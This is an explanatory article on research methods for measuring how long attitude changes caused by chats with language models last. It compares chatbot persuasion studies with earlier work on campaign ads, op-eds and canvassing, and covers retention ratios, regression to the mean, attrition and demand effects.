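# How long attitude shifts caused by conversations with language models persist

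## What does it mean for an attitude shift to last?

In survey research, an attitude is how far a person favours or agrees with something, such as a tax, a candidate or a conspiracy theory. Researchers usually ask people to rate their attitude on a scale from 0 to 100. A written conversation of about ten minutes with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can move these ratings by several points. Studies often treat this shift as a single end-point, according to *Talk2AI* (2026), which presents a dataset of people who talked to a model repeatedly over four weeks. Persistence is how much of the shift remains after days, weeks or months.

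In an election, the later figure usually matters most, since people may meet an argument in August and vote in November. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, argued that early advertising is a waste of money if a message's effect disappears within hours, whereas durable effects could add up over two years of campaigning. In public health, a vaccination appointment may fall weeks after the conversation that made someone willing to book it.

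How long attitude shifts last also affects how risky a model is. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) criticised OpenAI for rating the persuasion risk of its o1 model mainly on how persuasive a message seemed to raters, and argued for measuring attitudes directly, both immediately and in the long run. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A ranking of models by their effect minutes after a chat will still hold months later only if those effects fade at roughly the same rate.

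### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one type of experiment, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) includes every step of it. Participants, all online survey takers, read a statement about one of ten British policy questions and answered three questions about it on a 0 to 100 scale. The average of the three answers was their attitude score. Software then randomly assigned each person to talk to a model instructed to win them over to the statement, a human persuader, or a model that chatted about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations had a median length of 14 minutes and six exchanges. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again.

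Many experiments stop there, but in this one the researchers invited participants back in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and asked those who returned the same three questions. A survey like this, which repeats the questions without any new persuasion, is called a follow-up.

Other teams follow the same sequence but change the details. Chen, Kalla and colleagues used five-point agreement scales, showed their comparison group an unrelated video and measured attitudes again after five weeks. Some studies give the comparison group a conversation instead. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how models influence views on policy proposals, included a control chat partly because six of its twelve topics concerned relations between people and chatbots. On those topics, using a chatbot might change someone's mind regardless of what it argued.

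### Why a person's own change is not the effect

A participant's rating can change between two surveys for reasons other than persuasion. People read the news, reconsider, or tick a slightly different number on a different day. Subtracting the first rating from the second therefore doesn't measure persuasion alone. Medicine has the same problem because many patients recover without help, and Kypri (2020), in *Interpretation of within-group change in randomised trials*, calls this the principal reason for randomising patients to a control group.

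Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to lie closer to the average when people give them a second time, can be mistaken for persuasion. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* describes it in trials of pain treatment, where patients tend to enrol when their pain is unusually bad and so look better later whatever they receive. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had participants rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. Their chatbot argued for leniency when the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Regression to the mean would therefore have looked just like persuasion, and the researchers ran extra analyses to exclude it.

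The remedy is to compare the groups with each other. Random assignment makes them alike on average before the conversation, and they then live through the same weeks and news. Subtracting one group's average opinion from the other's removes the effect of anything that moved both groups equally. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines the persuasive effect as the difference in average opinion, after treatment, between people who had a persuasive conversation and people who did not. Adjusting for each person's rating before the chat makes the estimate more precise.

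Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, simulated 10,000 trials in which both groups rose by the same average amount and the treatment did nothing. Testing each group against its own starting point produced a statistically significant rise in only one group in 37% of the trials, a pattern that researchers often misread as proof of a treatment effect. Comparing the groups directly produced a false positive in fewer than 5%.

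### Retention and decay

An invented experiment shows the arithmetic. The figures are average ratings on a 0 to 100 scale.

| | Before the chat | Minutes after | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat | 50 | 61 | 56 |
| Neutral chat | 50 | 51 | 52 |
| Difference between groups | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The persuaded group rose by 11 points, but the control group rose by one point without any persuasion. The immediate effect is therefore 61 minus 51, or 10 percentage points (pp), where one percentage point is one point on the scale. At follow-up the groups stand at 56 and 52, so 4 pp remain. Retention is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect:

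retention = (56 − 52) / (61 − 51) = 4 / 10 = 40%

Decay is the shrinking of the effect, here the loss of the other 60%. Someone who looked only at the persuaded group would see 6 of its 11 points left and report 55%, because the control group's drift to 52 would have passed for persuasion. The error can also run the other way. Had bad news about the policy pulled the control group down to 46 and the persuaded group to 50, the persuaded group would be back where it started and would seem to have lost everything, although the chat was still worth 4 points. (All this assumes that the people who return are still comparable across groups, which drop-out can upset.)

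Coppock used this ratio to measure persistence in a set of survey experiments, preferring it to the common practice of classifying effects as either persistent or not. Under that practice, an effect that falls just short of statistical significance at follow-up counts as gone, even when the best estimate is that half of it remains.

Coppock also pointed out that the ratio describes groups and cannot be read as the experience of a typical person. Retention of 40% could mean that everyone moved 10 points and kept four, or that four people in ten kept the whole change while the other six went back to their old view. In his own, more extreme example, half the sample responds at once and then reverts, while the other half responds only later. The average effect is the same at both times, so retention is 100%, yet nobody's change has lasted from the first measurement to the second. No experiment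 can show which of these has happened, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the conversation.

### How sure is the estimate?

Every experiment observes a limited number of people, and another sample would have given a somewhat different estimate. Researchers express this uncertainty as a range around the estimate, called a confidence interval. Suppose the 4 pp in the invented example came with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 7 pp. Roughly, effects within that range fit the data better than effects outside it, provided that the assumptions behind the calculation are right. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true effect over a long run of valid studies, not the probability that a particular interval contains it.

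Small effects measured months later often have intervals that include zero, which does not show that the effects have disappeared. In the 2026 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the estimated effect of the AI persuaders was 1.9 pp, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3, so the data fit poorly with no effect at all. The estimate for the human persuaders was 0.4 pp, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.9. The study could not detect a remaining effect of human persuasion, but a small one may exist, since the interval extends as high as the AI estimate. Testing whether the AI effect was larger at that point requires comparing the two directly. That comparison put the AI ahead by 1.5 pp, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4.

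### Vanishing, shrinking, holding and growing

After a conversation ends, its effect can disappear, shrink, hold steady or grow. In the invented experiment, the control group was at 52 at follow-up and the persuaded group was at 56, so the effect had shrunk from 10 points to 4. If the persuaded group had also been at 52, the effect would have disappeared. At 62 it would have held steady, and above 62 it would have grown.

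One follow-up is often not enough to tell whether an effect has leveled off or is still fading. If 4 percentage points remain after a month, the effect may still be that size a year later or may be shrinking toward zero, and only another follow-up can show which.

Whether a study can show that an effect lasted depends heavily on the study's precision. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether a guided conversation could make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. It reports 102% retention after 14 days in a sample of 400. The effect was 0.187 scale points at both measurements, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from about −0.09 to 0.09, so the data are also compatible with a loss of almost half the effect.

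Growth is the rarest of the four and the easiest to claim too early. Psychologists have long discussed a "sleeper effect", in which a message becomes more persuasive some time after people encounter it, but Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion* that more recent work has found it only in limited circumstances. Teng and colleagues describe the moral shifts they measured as strengthening over two weeks, and the measured effect did grow. But only 47 people took part in the follow-up, and their ratings at two weeks did not differ significantly from those they gave straight after the chat, so it is safer to say that the shifts held.

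### Persistence is not compounding

All four paths describe what happens to the effect of one conversation. Compounding occurs when each new conversation adds to the remaining effects of earlier ones. Baum and colleagues, who study partisan news, make the same distinction between the persistence of one exposure's effect and the accumulation of effects from many.

The persistence of one conversation's effect does not show whether the effects of repeated conversations compound. Suppose the person who is still 4 points up after a month has a second conversation on the same subject. It might add another 10 points and take them to 14. It might repeat arguments they already know and only bring them back to 10, or it might annoy them and have no effect. All three outcomes are consistent with 40% retention after the first conversation. Similarly, an effect that grows after a single conversation has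 not compounded, because no further conversation has added to it. To measure compounding, an experiment has to vary the number of conversations people have. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations "sustain or compound" the effects.

### Opinion, memory and behaviour

A change of opinion can last after the person has forgotten the chat that caused it. Forgetting is one plausible cause of decay, since an opinion that rests on a fact may weaken when the fact is forgotten. But people often form a judgment as they listen and keep it after forgetting the details. *The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions* reviews evidence for this, including a classic study of patients with Korsakoff's amnesia, a severe memory disorder. The patients saw two faces, one paired with a story of noble acts and the other with a story of cruel ones, and the researchers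 tested them at intervals of up to twenty days. Studies of this kind found that people can keep their evaluation of a person without explicitly remembering the information behind it. Someone may also remember a chatbot's arguments in detail but have returned to their old view.

A change of opinion also does not guarantee a change in behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both support for real petitions and actual signatures. Across 15 versions of the conversation, the increase in support had almost no correlation (0.05) with the increase in signatures. Attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The researchers caution that signing a petition takes little effort, and they leave higher-stakes behaviour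 such as vaccination to future studies.

Effects on behaviour can also last for a different length of time than the attitude shift itself. A signature stays on a petition even if the signer loses interest within a week, so a brief shift in attitude can have a permanent result if the person has a chance to act while it lasts. A lasting change in behaviour requires people to act again. The 2026 study of expert persuaders tested this with donations to Save the Children. About four and a half months after the conversation, participants received a new £1 bonus and decided how much of it to donate. By then the researchers could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the professional fundraisers.

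## How fast did persuasion fade before chatbots?

*How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) reports that most laboratory experiments of the 1960s and 1970s found that changes of opinion faded within days or weeks. Later studies examined real campaigns, newspaper articles and door-to-door canvassing. Their results range from no remaining effect after a week to clear effects after several months.

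### Television advertisements

In 2006 the re-election campaign of Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, let political scientists randomise its early advertising. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) report the experiment in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* The campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio advertisements. In 18 of the state's 20 media markets (areas that receive the same stations), the researchers randomised when the advertisements began and how heavily they ran on television. They could then compare markets with different amounts of advertising in the same week. Interviewers telephoned about 1,000 registered voters a day and asked about the candidates without mentioning the advertisements.

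Voter support for Perry averaged 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the television advertisements ran, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. The effect in the following week was −0.17 points, so retention after one week was about zero. The main advertisement contained little argument. It showed landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry spoke of pride in Texas. Gerber and colleagues concluded that it had briefly brought favourable thoughts to mind without changing voters' settled judgment of the governor.

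To trace the decay day by day, Hill and colleagues matched roughly 12,000 telephone interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign with the advertisements that had run in each person's media market up to the time of the interview. Nobody had randomised these advertisements, so the evidence on cause is weaker than in Texas. But they found no effect among people who said they never watched television news, as one would expect if the advertisements caused the effect. Per viewing, an advertisement shown on the day of the interview had 38 times the impact of one shown in the previous six weeks. They put the half-life, the time in which an effect loses half its size, at about four days. It was one to two days for state and congressional races in 2006 and about three days for the 2012 presidential race.

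Most of the effect faded in the first few days, and the rest faded slowly. Hill and colleagues estimate that 5 to 10% of it survived six weeks in 2000, whereas less than 0.1% would have remained if it had halved every four days, as the headline half-life suggests. This uneven decay makes the half-life sensitive to the curve that researchers fit to the data. One type of curve gave two days and another gave 11. The two curves that fitted best both imply a half-life shorter than four days.

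A large immediate effect did not predict a durable one. Hill and colleagues simulated a candidate who airs two advertisements per viewer per day against an opponent's one. In the lower-level races, the candidate gained about 2.5 points the same day, but the gain was gone within about five days. In the presidential race, the same-day gain was only 0.5 points, but part of it lasted for weeks.

Even short-lived effects influenced votes. In county voting returns from 2000, each viewing of an advertisement on the day before the election had about 28 times the impact of a viewing in the preceding six weeks.

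### Newspaper op-eds

An op-ed, a newspaper opinion article by an outside writer, gives the reader several minutes of argument instead of 30 seconds of images. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) tested five real op-eds, all arguing for libertarian positions on subjects such as a flat tax and health care for veterans. They randomly assigned 3,567 online workers to read one of the op-eds, which took two to four minutes on average, or nothing. Everyone answered the same policy questions immediately afterwards and again after 10 and 30 days.

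Right after reading an article, people were 0.43 to 0.92 points closer to the writer's view on a seven-point scale, depending on the article. That is about 7 to 15 points on a 0 to 100 scale, comparable to the shifts chatbots produce. Ten days later, about half of the effect remained. It had shrunk hardly any further by day 30, although the researchers had expected it to.

They suggest that the immediate effect came partly from the article making certain considerations prominent, which wore off, and partly from what it taught readers, which lasted. Part of the first measurement may also not have been persuasion at all. Coppock notes that just after reading, people may give the answer they think the researchers want, and feel no such pressure later. Either way, a follow-up at 10 days would have given nearly the same result as one at 30, while the effect measured minutes after reading was twice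 as large.

A second experiment studied people whose work involves policy, including journalists, congressional staff, academics and bankers, 2,169 of whom completed the first survey. The articles changed their views less, but again about half of the effect remained after 10 days.

The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one reason why the effects of op-eds outlasted those of advertisements. Perry's advertisements ran during a campaign and reached people in the background as they watched evening television. The op-ed readers were taking a survey, had the article in front of them and saw no reply from the other side. Coppock and colleagues accept that their estimates may be an upper bound for the effect of op-eds on people who come across them in a newspaper and can skip them.

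### Conversations on the doorstep

The longest-lasting effects in this literature come from canvassing, in which volunteers or staff talk to voters at their doors. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied 56 canvassers in the Miami area who held conversations of about 10 minutes to reduce prejudice against transgender people. The control group talked about recycling instead. The researchers invited the 501 voters who came to the door to take online surveys that began three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months later. The surveys included dozens of unrelated questions so that voters wouldn't connect them with the visit.

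Voters in the treatment group felt about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a "feeling thermometer", a rating scale for groups, and they remained more accepting than the control group in all four surveys. The conversations also increased support for a law against discrimination, but this difference appeared only from the six-week survey on, when the researchers began to define "transgender" in the question. It was 0.36 points in that survey, on a scale from −3 to +3. Both groups then watched an advertisement attacking such laws, which lowered their support. By the three-month survey, support had returned to its earlier level, and the gap between the groups was still 0.30 points.

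Unlike an advertisement, the canvassers could get voters to do much of the talking and, when the conversation went well, much of the persuading. They asked voters for their opinion and had them explain it, and they showed a video with arguments from both sides. They then asked each voter to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see a parallel with transgender people's experience. At the end, they asked whether and how the conversation had changed the voter's mind.

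*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) tested which part of this mattered. Across three experiments, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places. The first experiment, on unauthorised immigrants, compared two versions of the conversation. In the full version, canvassers exchanged personal stories with the voter, such as a time when someone had shown them compassion, and listened without judging hostile remarks. They also corrected misconceptions and argued for inclusive policies. The short version kept the corrections and arguments but dropped the stories. The short version had no detectable effect, while the full version's effect was still present three to six months later.

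The table shows the effects of the story-based conversations in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. In the second experiment the canvassers also showed a video, and in the third they spoke to voters by phone.

| Conversation | Outcome | 1 week | 1 month | 3–6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants, at the door | Support for policies | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| | Reduction in prejudice | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
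| Transgender people, at the door | Support for policies | 0.09 | 0.07 | not measured |
| | Reduction in prejudice | 0.09 | 0.09 | not measured |
| Transgender people, by telephone | Support for policies | 0.03 | 0.03 | not measured |
| | Reduction in prejudice | 0.05 | 0.06 | not measured |

These effects are durable but small. In the immigration experiment, the share of inclusive policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. The figures include people who opened the door but declined to talk, so the effect on those who did talk was somewhat larger.

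The full conversation averaged 11 minutes and the short one five, but the second experiment makes it less likely that length explains the difference in their effects. Some canvassers in that experiment only showed and discussed a video of a transgender woman telling her story, without telling their own or asking for the voter's. Those visits were shorter, but the researchers could not distinguish their effects from those of the longer ones, so voters evidently did not have to tell a story themselves. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) later separated three storytelling techniques and found support for "perspective-getting", in which the voter hears about the experiences of someone from the other group.

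Talking to voters does not generally have lasting effects. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, another study by the same pair, combined 40 field experiments on ordinary campaign contact and found that it had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose in general elections. Nine new experiments also found an average effect of zero. Campaigns did persuade people they contacted long before election day when the effect was measured immediately, but that effect decayed.

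### Repeated and competing messages

All of these studies except those of advertising tested a single exposure. In ordinary life people hear from the same sources repeatedly, and Hill and colleagues argue that a steady flow of messages can sustain an effect that would otherwise vanish. In their simulated presidential campaign, a two-to-one advantage in advertisements over six weeks added 2.9 points on election day. About half of that came from the final week, and the rest came from the small effects that remained from each day of the previous five weeks. They found no such build-up in the lower-level races.

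Broockman and Kalla tested a month of repeated exposure in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025). Their experiment involved 763 regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American channel, who typically watched about 14 hours of it a week, Fortune (2022) reported. In September 2020 the researchers paid a randomly chosen group of them to watch up to seven hours a week of its more liberal rival CNN instead. After four weeks this group knew more about Donald Trump's positions, believed less misinformation about Joe Biden and had changed its view on some issues, according to PolitiFact. One reason is that the CNN group was hearing things for the first time, because each network tends to leave out information that would hurt its own side. The researchers call this omission partisan coverage filtering, as Picot explains in *Priority Theme Spotlight*.

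The viewers paid to watch CNN went back to Fox once the study ended, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. This makes it harder to measure how long their new opinions lasted, because a later survey would record the same return to an old opinion whether a viewer had forgotten what CNN reported or Fox had persuaded them again.

Chong and Druckman (2010) exposed people to competing messages, either together or days or weeks apart. Messages that arrived together tended to cancel out. When they were separated, most people leaned towards the latest one, because the earlier one had faded. Hill and colleagues describe a related result by the same pair, in which strong arguments changed attitudes to urban growth but most of the change was gone 21 days later. The exception was a small group who scored highest on "need for cognition", a measure of how inclined people are to think hard about what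 they hear.

In another experiment in their review, Mitchell (2012) gave people one new policy position of an invented candidate each week. The newest position dominated each week's evaluation and overrode the previous ones. An early persuader is therefore at a disadvantage, because the effect shrinks on its own and the opponent then speaks to people who have mostly lost it. Hill and colleagues point to the 2010 race for governor of California. Meg Whitman outspent Jerry Brown by $140 million to $25 million, much of it on summer advertising, and led until mid-September. Brown then began to spend and won comfortably.

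### What to expect of a ten-minute conversation

Persuasion from advertising faded fastest. None of the effect was left after a week in Texas, and 5 to 10% was left after six weeks in the 2000 presidential race. The effect of the op-eds lasted longest, with about half left after a month.

Canvassing looks more durable than either, but its figures are not comparable because the first survey came three or four days after the visit, so the size of the immediate effect is unknown. In the immigration experiment, the effect on support for inclusive policies was 0.11 after a week and 0.08 about four and a half months later, so 73% of the first-week effect remained. If the effect had already halved during that first week, a loss similar to that of the op-eds over 10 days, only 36% of the immediate effect would have remained at the later survey.

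Chatting with a language model about a policy is most like reading the op-eds, because paid volunteers read several minutes of argument on a screen, although in a chat they can also reply, as voters can to a canvasser at the door. These studies suggest that between a tenth and a half of the immediate effect would remain after a month, probably nearer a half, and perhaps a third after four or five months. None of them found that well over half remained at one month when the initial effect was measured within minutes of exposure.

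## How do researchers measure what remains?

Researchers who study chatbots measure persistence in three ways. They assign one conversation and survey people again later, assign a series of conversations with a measurement after each, or give people an assistant to use freely for weeks. They can also analyze the same follow-up data in different ways, and the results can seem to conflict about whether any of the attitude shift lasted.

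### One conversation, a series, or free use

The simplest design, used by Hackenburg and colleagues, is a single conversation with a later follow-up. Any difference left between the groups comes from that conversation or from what it led people to do afterwards, such as reading more about the policy. The design therefore suits measuring decay, but it can't show what a second conversation would have added.

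A series of conversations lets researchers track attitudes over time instead of measuring only a single end-point. In *Talk2AI*, each participant discussed the same topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) with the same model across four weeks. Changes across such a series can be hard to interpret. Suppose someone starts at 50, scores 60 after the first chat and 62 after the second. They may have kept all 10 points and gained two more, or they may have slipped back to 54 during the week and then gained eight. Researchers need a measurement just before the second chat to tell which happened.

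Interpreting a rise over time also requires a comparison group. *Talk2AI* randomised which of four models each participant talked to. Comparing those groups shows whether one model shifts attitudes more than another, but not how the effect of four weeks of conversation compares with having none.

The design closest to ordinary life lets participants use a chatbot freely. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Because participants chose what to talk about, the experiment measures the effect of having such an assistant, which depends on both how often the policy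 comes up and how good the arguments are. A small effect could therefore mean that the policy rarely came up or that the arguments were weak.

A survey after eight weeks of conversations measures what remains of the early conversations' effects plus the effects of the recent ones. To find out how long this combined effect lasts, researchers have to end the exposure and survey people again later. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, except that their treatment was giving up AI. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group was less lonely at the end of the treatment, and still was two weeks after going back to AI. The study measured loneliness rather than attitudes, but the same schedule would work for studying persuasion.

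### Comparing the groups as chance formed them

The simplest and most trustworthy analysis is to compare the randomly assigned groups again at follow-up. Researchers keep everyone who returns in their original group, regardless of how their chat went or whether their rating moved at first. The result is a causal effect as long as drop-out has not made the groups unlike each other. The comparison also picks up any effect that appeared only some time after the chat.

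The weakness of a follow-up measurement is that it needs many participants. People's ratings still vary as much as before when the effect shrinks, and precision improves only with the square root of the sample size. Suppose an experiment has just enough participants to detect its immediate effect reliably. If a third of the effect remains after a month, the follow-up needs nine times as many people to detect it equally well. But it has fewer people than the original experiment, because some don't return.

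### The persistence regression

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, met this problem in an experiment on the 2024 US presidential election. A model argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and the researchers surveyed participants again more than a month later. They reasoned that a person whose view did not move at first has nothing to retain and only adds noise to the comparison between groups. Their alternative uses the size of each person's own immediate change:

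(t2 − t0) = b0 + b1 × (t1 − t0) + b2 × t0

Here t0 is the rating before the chat, t1 the rating minutes after it, and t2 the rating at follow-up. Moving t0 to the right-hand side gives an equivalent form, which predicts the follow-up attitude from the two earlier ones:

t2 = b0 + b1 × t1 + (1 − b1 + b2) × t0

The persistence coefficient is b1. Suppose two people both answered 50 before the chat, and one answered 60 after it and the other 70. If b1 is 0.4, the equation predicts that they will be 4 points apart at follow-up. A value of 1 would mean that the whole 10-point difference carried over, and a value of 0 would mean that the immediate change does not help predict the later attitude.

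To test the method, Lin and colleagues simulated 400 combinations of sample size, effect size, persistence and noise, running each 1,000 times. Some of the effect persisted in every simulation, so a perfect method would have detected it every time. The comparison by assignment detected it in 41% of the combinations, and the regression in 85%. The average b1 matched the true rate of persistence in every case. Two of the journal's referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, wrote in the published peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that they were not comfortable fully evaluating the simulation-based modelling. They suggested that a statistical expert look at it, and later supported publication.

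The regression has more statistical power, but it does not use random assignment. Its coefficient is a correlation between two changes, so anything that moves both later ratings but not the first will bias it. If a participant saw a damaging news story about Harris halfway through the session, both later ratings might fall, and the drop would look like lasting persuasion. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider such events very unlikely, because only about eight minutes of conversation separated the first two ratings.

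Regression to the mean can cause similar trouble without any outside event. Suppose nobody changes their mind, and each rating is a person's steady opinion plus random error. Someone who happened to answer too low at the start will seem to have risen on both later occasions. Lin and colleagues include t0 in the equation to guard against this. Without it, their coefficient for Harris supporters' likelihood of voting was 0.55 instead of 0.39.

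But including t0 removes only part of the problem, because two imprecise readings of an opinion predict a third better than one does. If slips make up a tenth of the variation in ratings, b1 is about 0.47 in a large sample even if the conversations persuade no one. The simulations could not reveal this because every difference between the first two ratings in them was an effect of the conversation. Slips matter less when conversations change people's opinions more and by more varied amounts.

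It therefore helps to report both analyses, as Lin and colleagues did. For candidate preference, the regression estimated persistence at 34%, while the comparison by assignment implied 26% and could not rule out zero.

### Two shootings and their aftermath

The two analyses gave very different impressions in Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. The researchers ran one experiment within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and another within days of the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants described in their own words what they thought had happened. The analysis covers those with a conspiratorial view, 472 in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment.

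The researchers assigned half of the participants to talk to Google's Gemini, which had instructions to argue them out of their theory. A quarter read a list of facts about the event, and the other quarter debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. The debunking chats took about seven minutes and, compared with the cats-and-dogs debates, reduced people's belief in their theory by 7.0 points out of 100 in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment.

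In 34 of the Kirk chats, the model generated the false statement that nobody had killed Kirk, who died after its training data ended. The researchers kept these chats in the main analysis because discarding them would have removed people from only one of the randomly assigned groups.

Both follow-ups used a new event. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman was hiding on Trump's property, and 270 of the original believers answered a survey about it. The debunking group had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth, compared with the two control groups combined (odds ratio 0.52, 95% CI 0.31 to 0.84). The researchers had not preregistered the Trump experiment, meaning they had not publicly fixed the analysis in advance.

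They did preregister the Kirk follow-up. About a month after the Kirk conversations, 872 of the believers answered questions about a mass shooting and arson attack at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan. They also rated general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that small secret groups control world politics. The table shows both analyses. Group differences are in points on a 0 to 100 scale, and negative numbers mean less belief among people who had the debunking chat.

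| | Church attack | General conspiracy beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between groups, by assignment | −0.46 (−3.30 to 2.37) | −3.33 (−6.57 to −0.09) |
| Persistence coefficient, everyone | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.22) | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.30) |
| Persistence coefficient, debunking group only | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Persistence coefficient, control groups only | 0.26 | 0.20 |

For the church attack, assignment to the debunking chat made no detectable difference, yet the persistence coefficient is clearly above zero. These results are compatible. Among those who returned, the chat had lowered average belief in Kirk conspiracies across three questions by 6.4 points. Multiplying this by the regression's estimate of the share that carried over gives a reduction of about 0.8 points, well inside the interval from −3.30 to 2.37. The follow-up was too small to confirm or exclude an effect of that size.

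General conspiracy belief was lower in the debunking group, but the difference was barely significant, and it was no longer significant once the researchers weighted the results for drop-out. An earlier, larger study had found that debunking reduced such beliefs by 2.46 points. Here too the follow-up had little power, as the researchers calculated that it had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of 2.5 points.

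The last row of the table shows that the coefficient does not measure the chat's effect. The cats-and-dogs chats did not try to change anyone's beliefs, yet the regression gives coefficients at least as high for the controls as for the debunking group, though the control estimates are imprecise. Costello and colleagues expect this because they think any change of belief should partly persist, whatever caused it, and that the debunking chat just caused more change. But imprecise ratings would also produce positive coefficients in every group. The researchers call the persistence results "merely suggestive" because random assignment does not identify them.

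The follow-up included questions about the Michigan church attack and about conspiracies in general, but participants did not rate their theory about Kirk again. Someone could have given up that theory for good and still suspected a cover-up in Michigan, or returned to it and seen nothing suspicious in the church attack. The coefficient of 0.12 therefore describes how far a change of belief spread to a new event, not the share of the original shift that survived.

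### Traps in the retention ratio

Even when a follow-up repeats the original questions, the retention ratio can mislead if its two numbers come from different groups of people. In the Trump experiment, the immediate effect was 9.1 points among believers who later returned and 4.6 among those who did not, for an average of 7.5, although chance could explain the gap. If the follow-up had asked about the original theory and found 3 points remaining, retention would have been 33% measured against the returners' own immediate effect, but 40% measured against everyone's.

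The ratio is also unstable when the immediate effect is small. Suppose an experiment measures the immediate effect to within 1.5 points either way. If the measured effect is 10 points at first and 4 later, retention is 40%, but the uncertainty in the first number means it could be anywhere from 35 to 47%. If the measured effect is 2 points at first and 0.8 later, retention is again 40%, but it could be anywhere from 23 to 160%. Uncertainty in the follow-up measurement widens both ranges further.

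The moral judgment experiment by Teng and colleagues had both problems. Its index of persuasion was 0.107 higher after the moral chat than after the neutral one at the first measurement, and 0.128 higher two weeks later, a retention of 120%. But the immediate comparison used only 51 people and the later one 45. The test result implies an interval of almost zero to about 0.25 for the later difference, so the data fit near-total decay of the effect about as well as a doubling.

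A statistically significant effect at follow-up shows that some of the effect remains, but it can be misread as showing that none has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues found a significant effect of 1.9 pp after five to ten months, but the immediate effect had been 12.9 pp. To claim that an effect has not faded, researchers have to test the difference between the two measurements and show that its interval excludes any sizeable loss. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* includes a test of this difference, but the interval leaves room for a considerable decline.

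### Pleasing the researcher

All these calculations assume that the ratings reflect what people think. Coppock worried that the op-ed readers might give the answer the researchers seemed to want, and people who have just finished a persuasive chat might do the same. Psychologists call this a demand effect.

Researchers can check for a demand effect, in which participants report the change they think the researchers want, by telling participants the study's purpose. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, the researchers told some participants that the AI would try to persuade them. If people were complying with what they took to be the aim, telling them the aim should have made the effect larger. Belief fell by 9.1 points in this group, about 1.8 points less than in the standard version, but the researchers could not distinguish this difference from zero (95% credible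 interval −6.1 to 2.5). The result counts against a large demand effect, though the warning may also have made some people more resistant, which would hide any extra compliance in others.

A long delay is a more natural safeguard. Costello and colleagues think it implausible that participants would remember what the researchers seemed to want after one or two months. Their follow-ups also asked about new events, so even someone who remembered the chat would have had to work out the connection. Repeating the original questions offers less protection because people may recognise the survey and try to match their previous answers. Researchers can guard against this by disguising the survey, as Broockman and Kalla did in the canvassing study.

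If demand effects inflate the first measurement and then wear off, they make persuasion look less durable than it is. Suppose 3 of the 10 points measured right after a chat came from politeness and 7 from a real change of mind. If 4 points remain a month later, the usual calculation gives 40% retention (4/10), but people have kept 57% of the real change (4/7).

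## What if participants do not come back?

A follow-up survey measures only the people who answer it, and researchers call the loss of the others attrition. In the British experiments that compared AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues lost 3.5 to 5% of participants between the start of a conversation and the ratings straight after it. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the 4,055 people who had discussed policies answered the follow-up, so 31% were missing.

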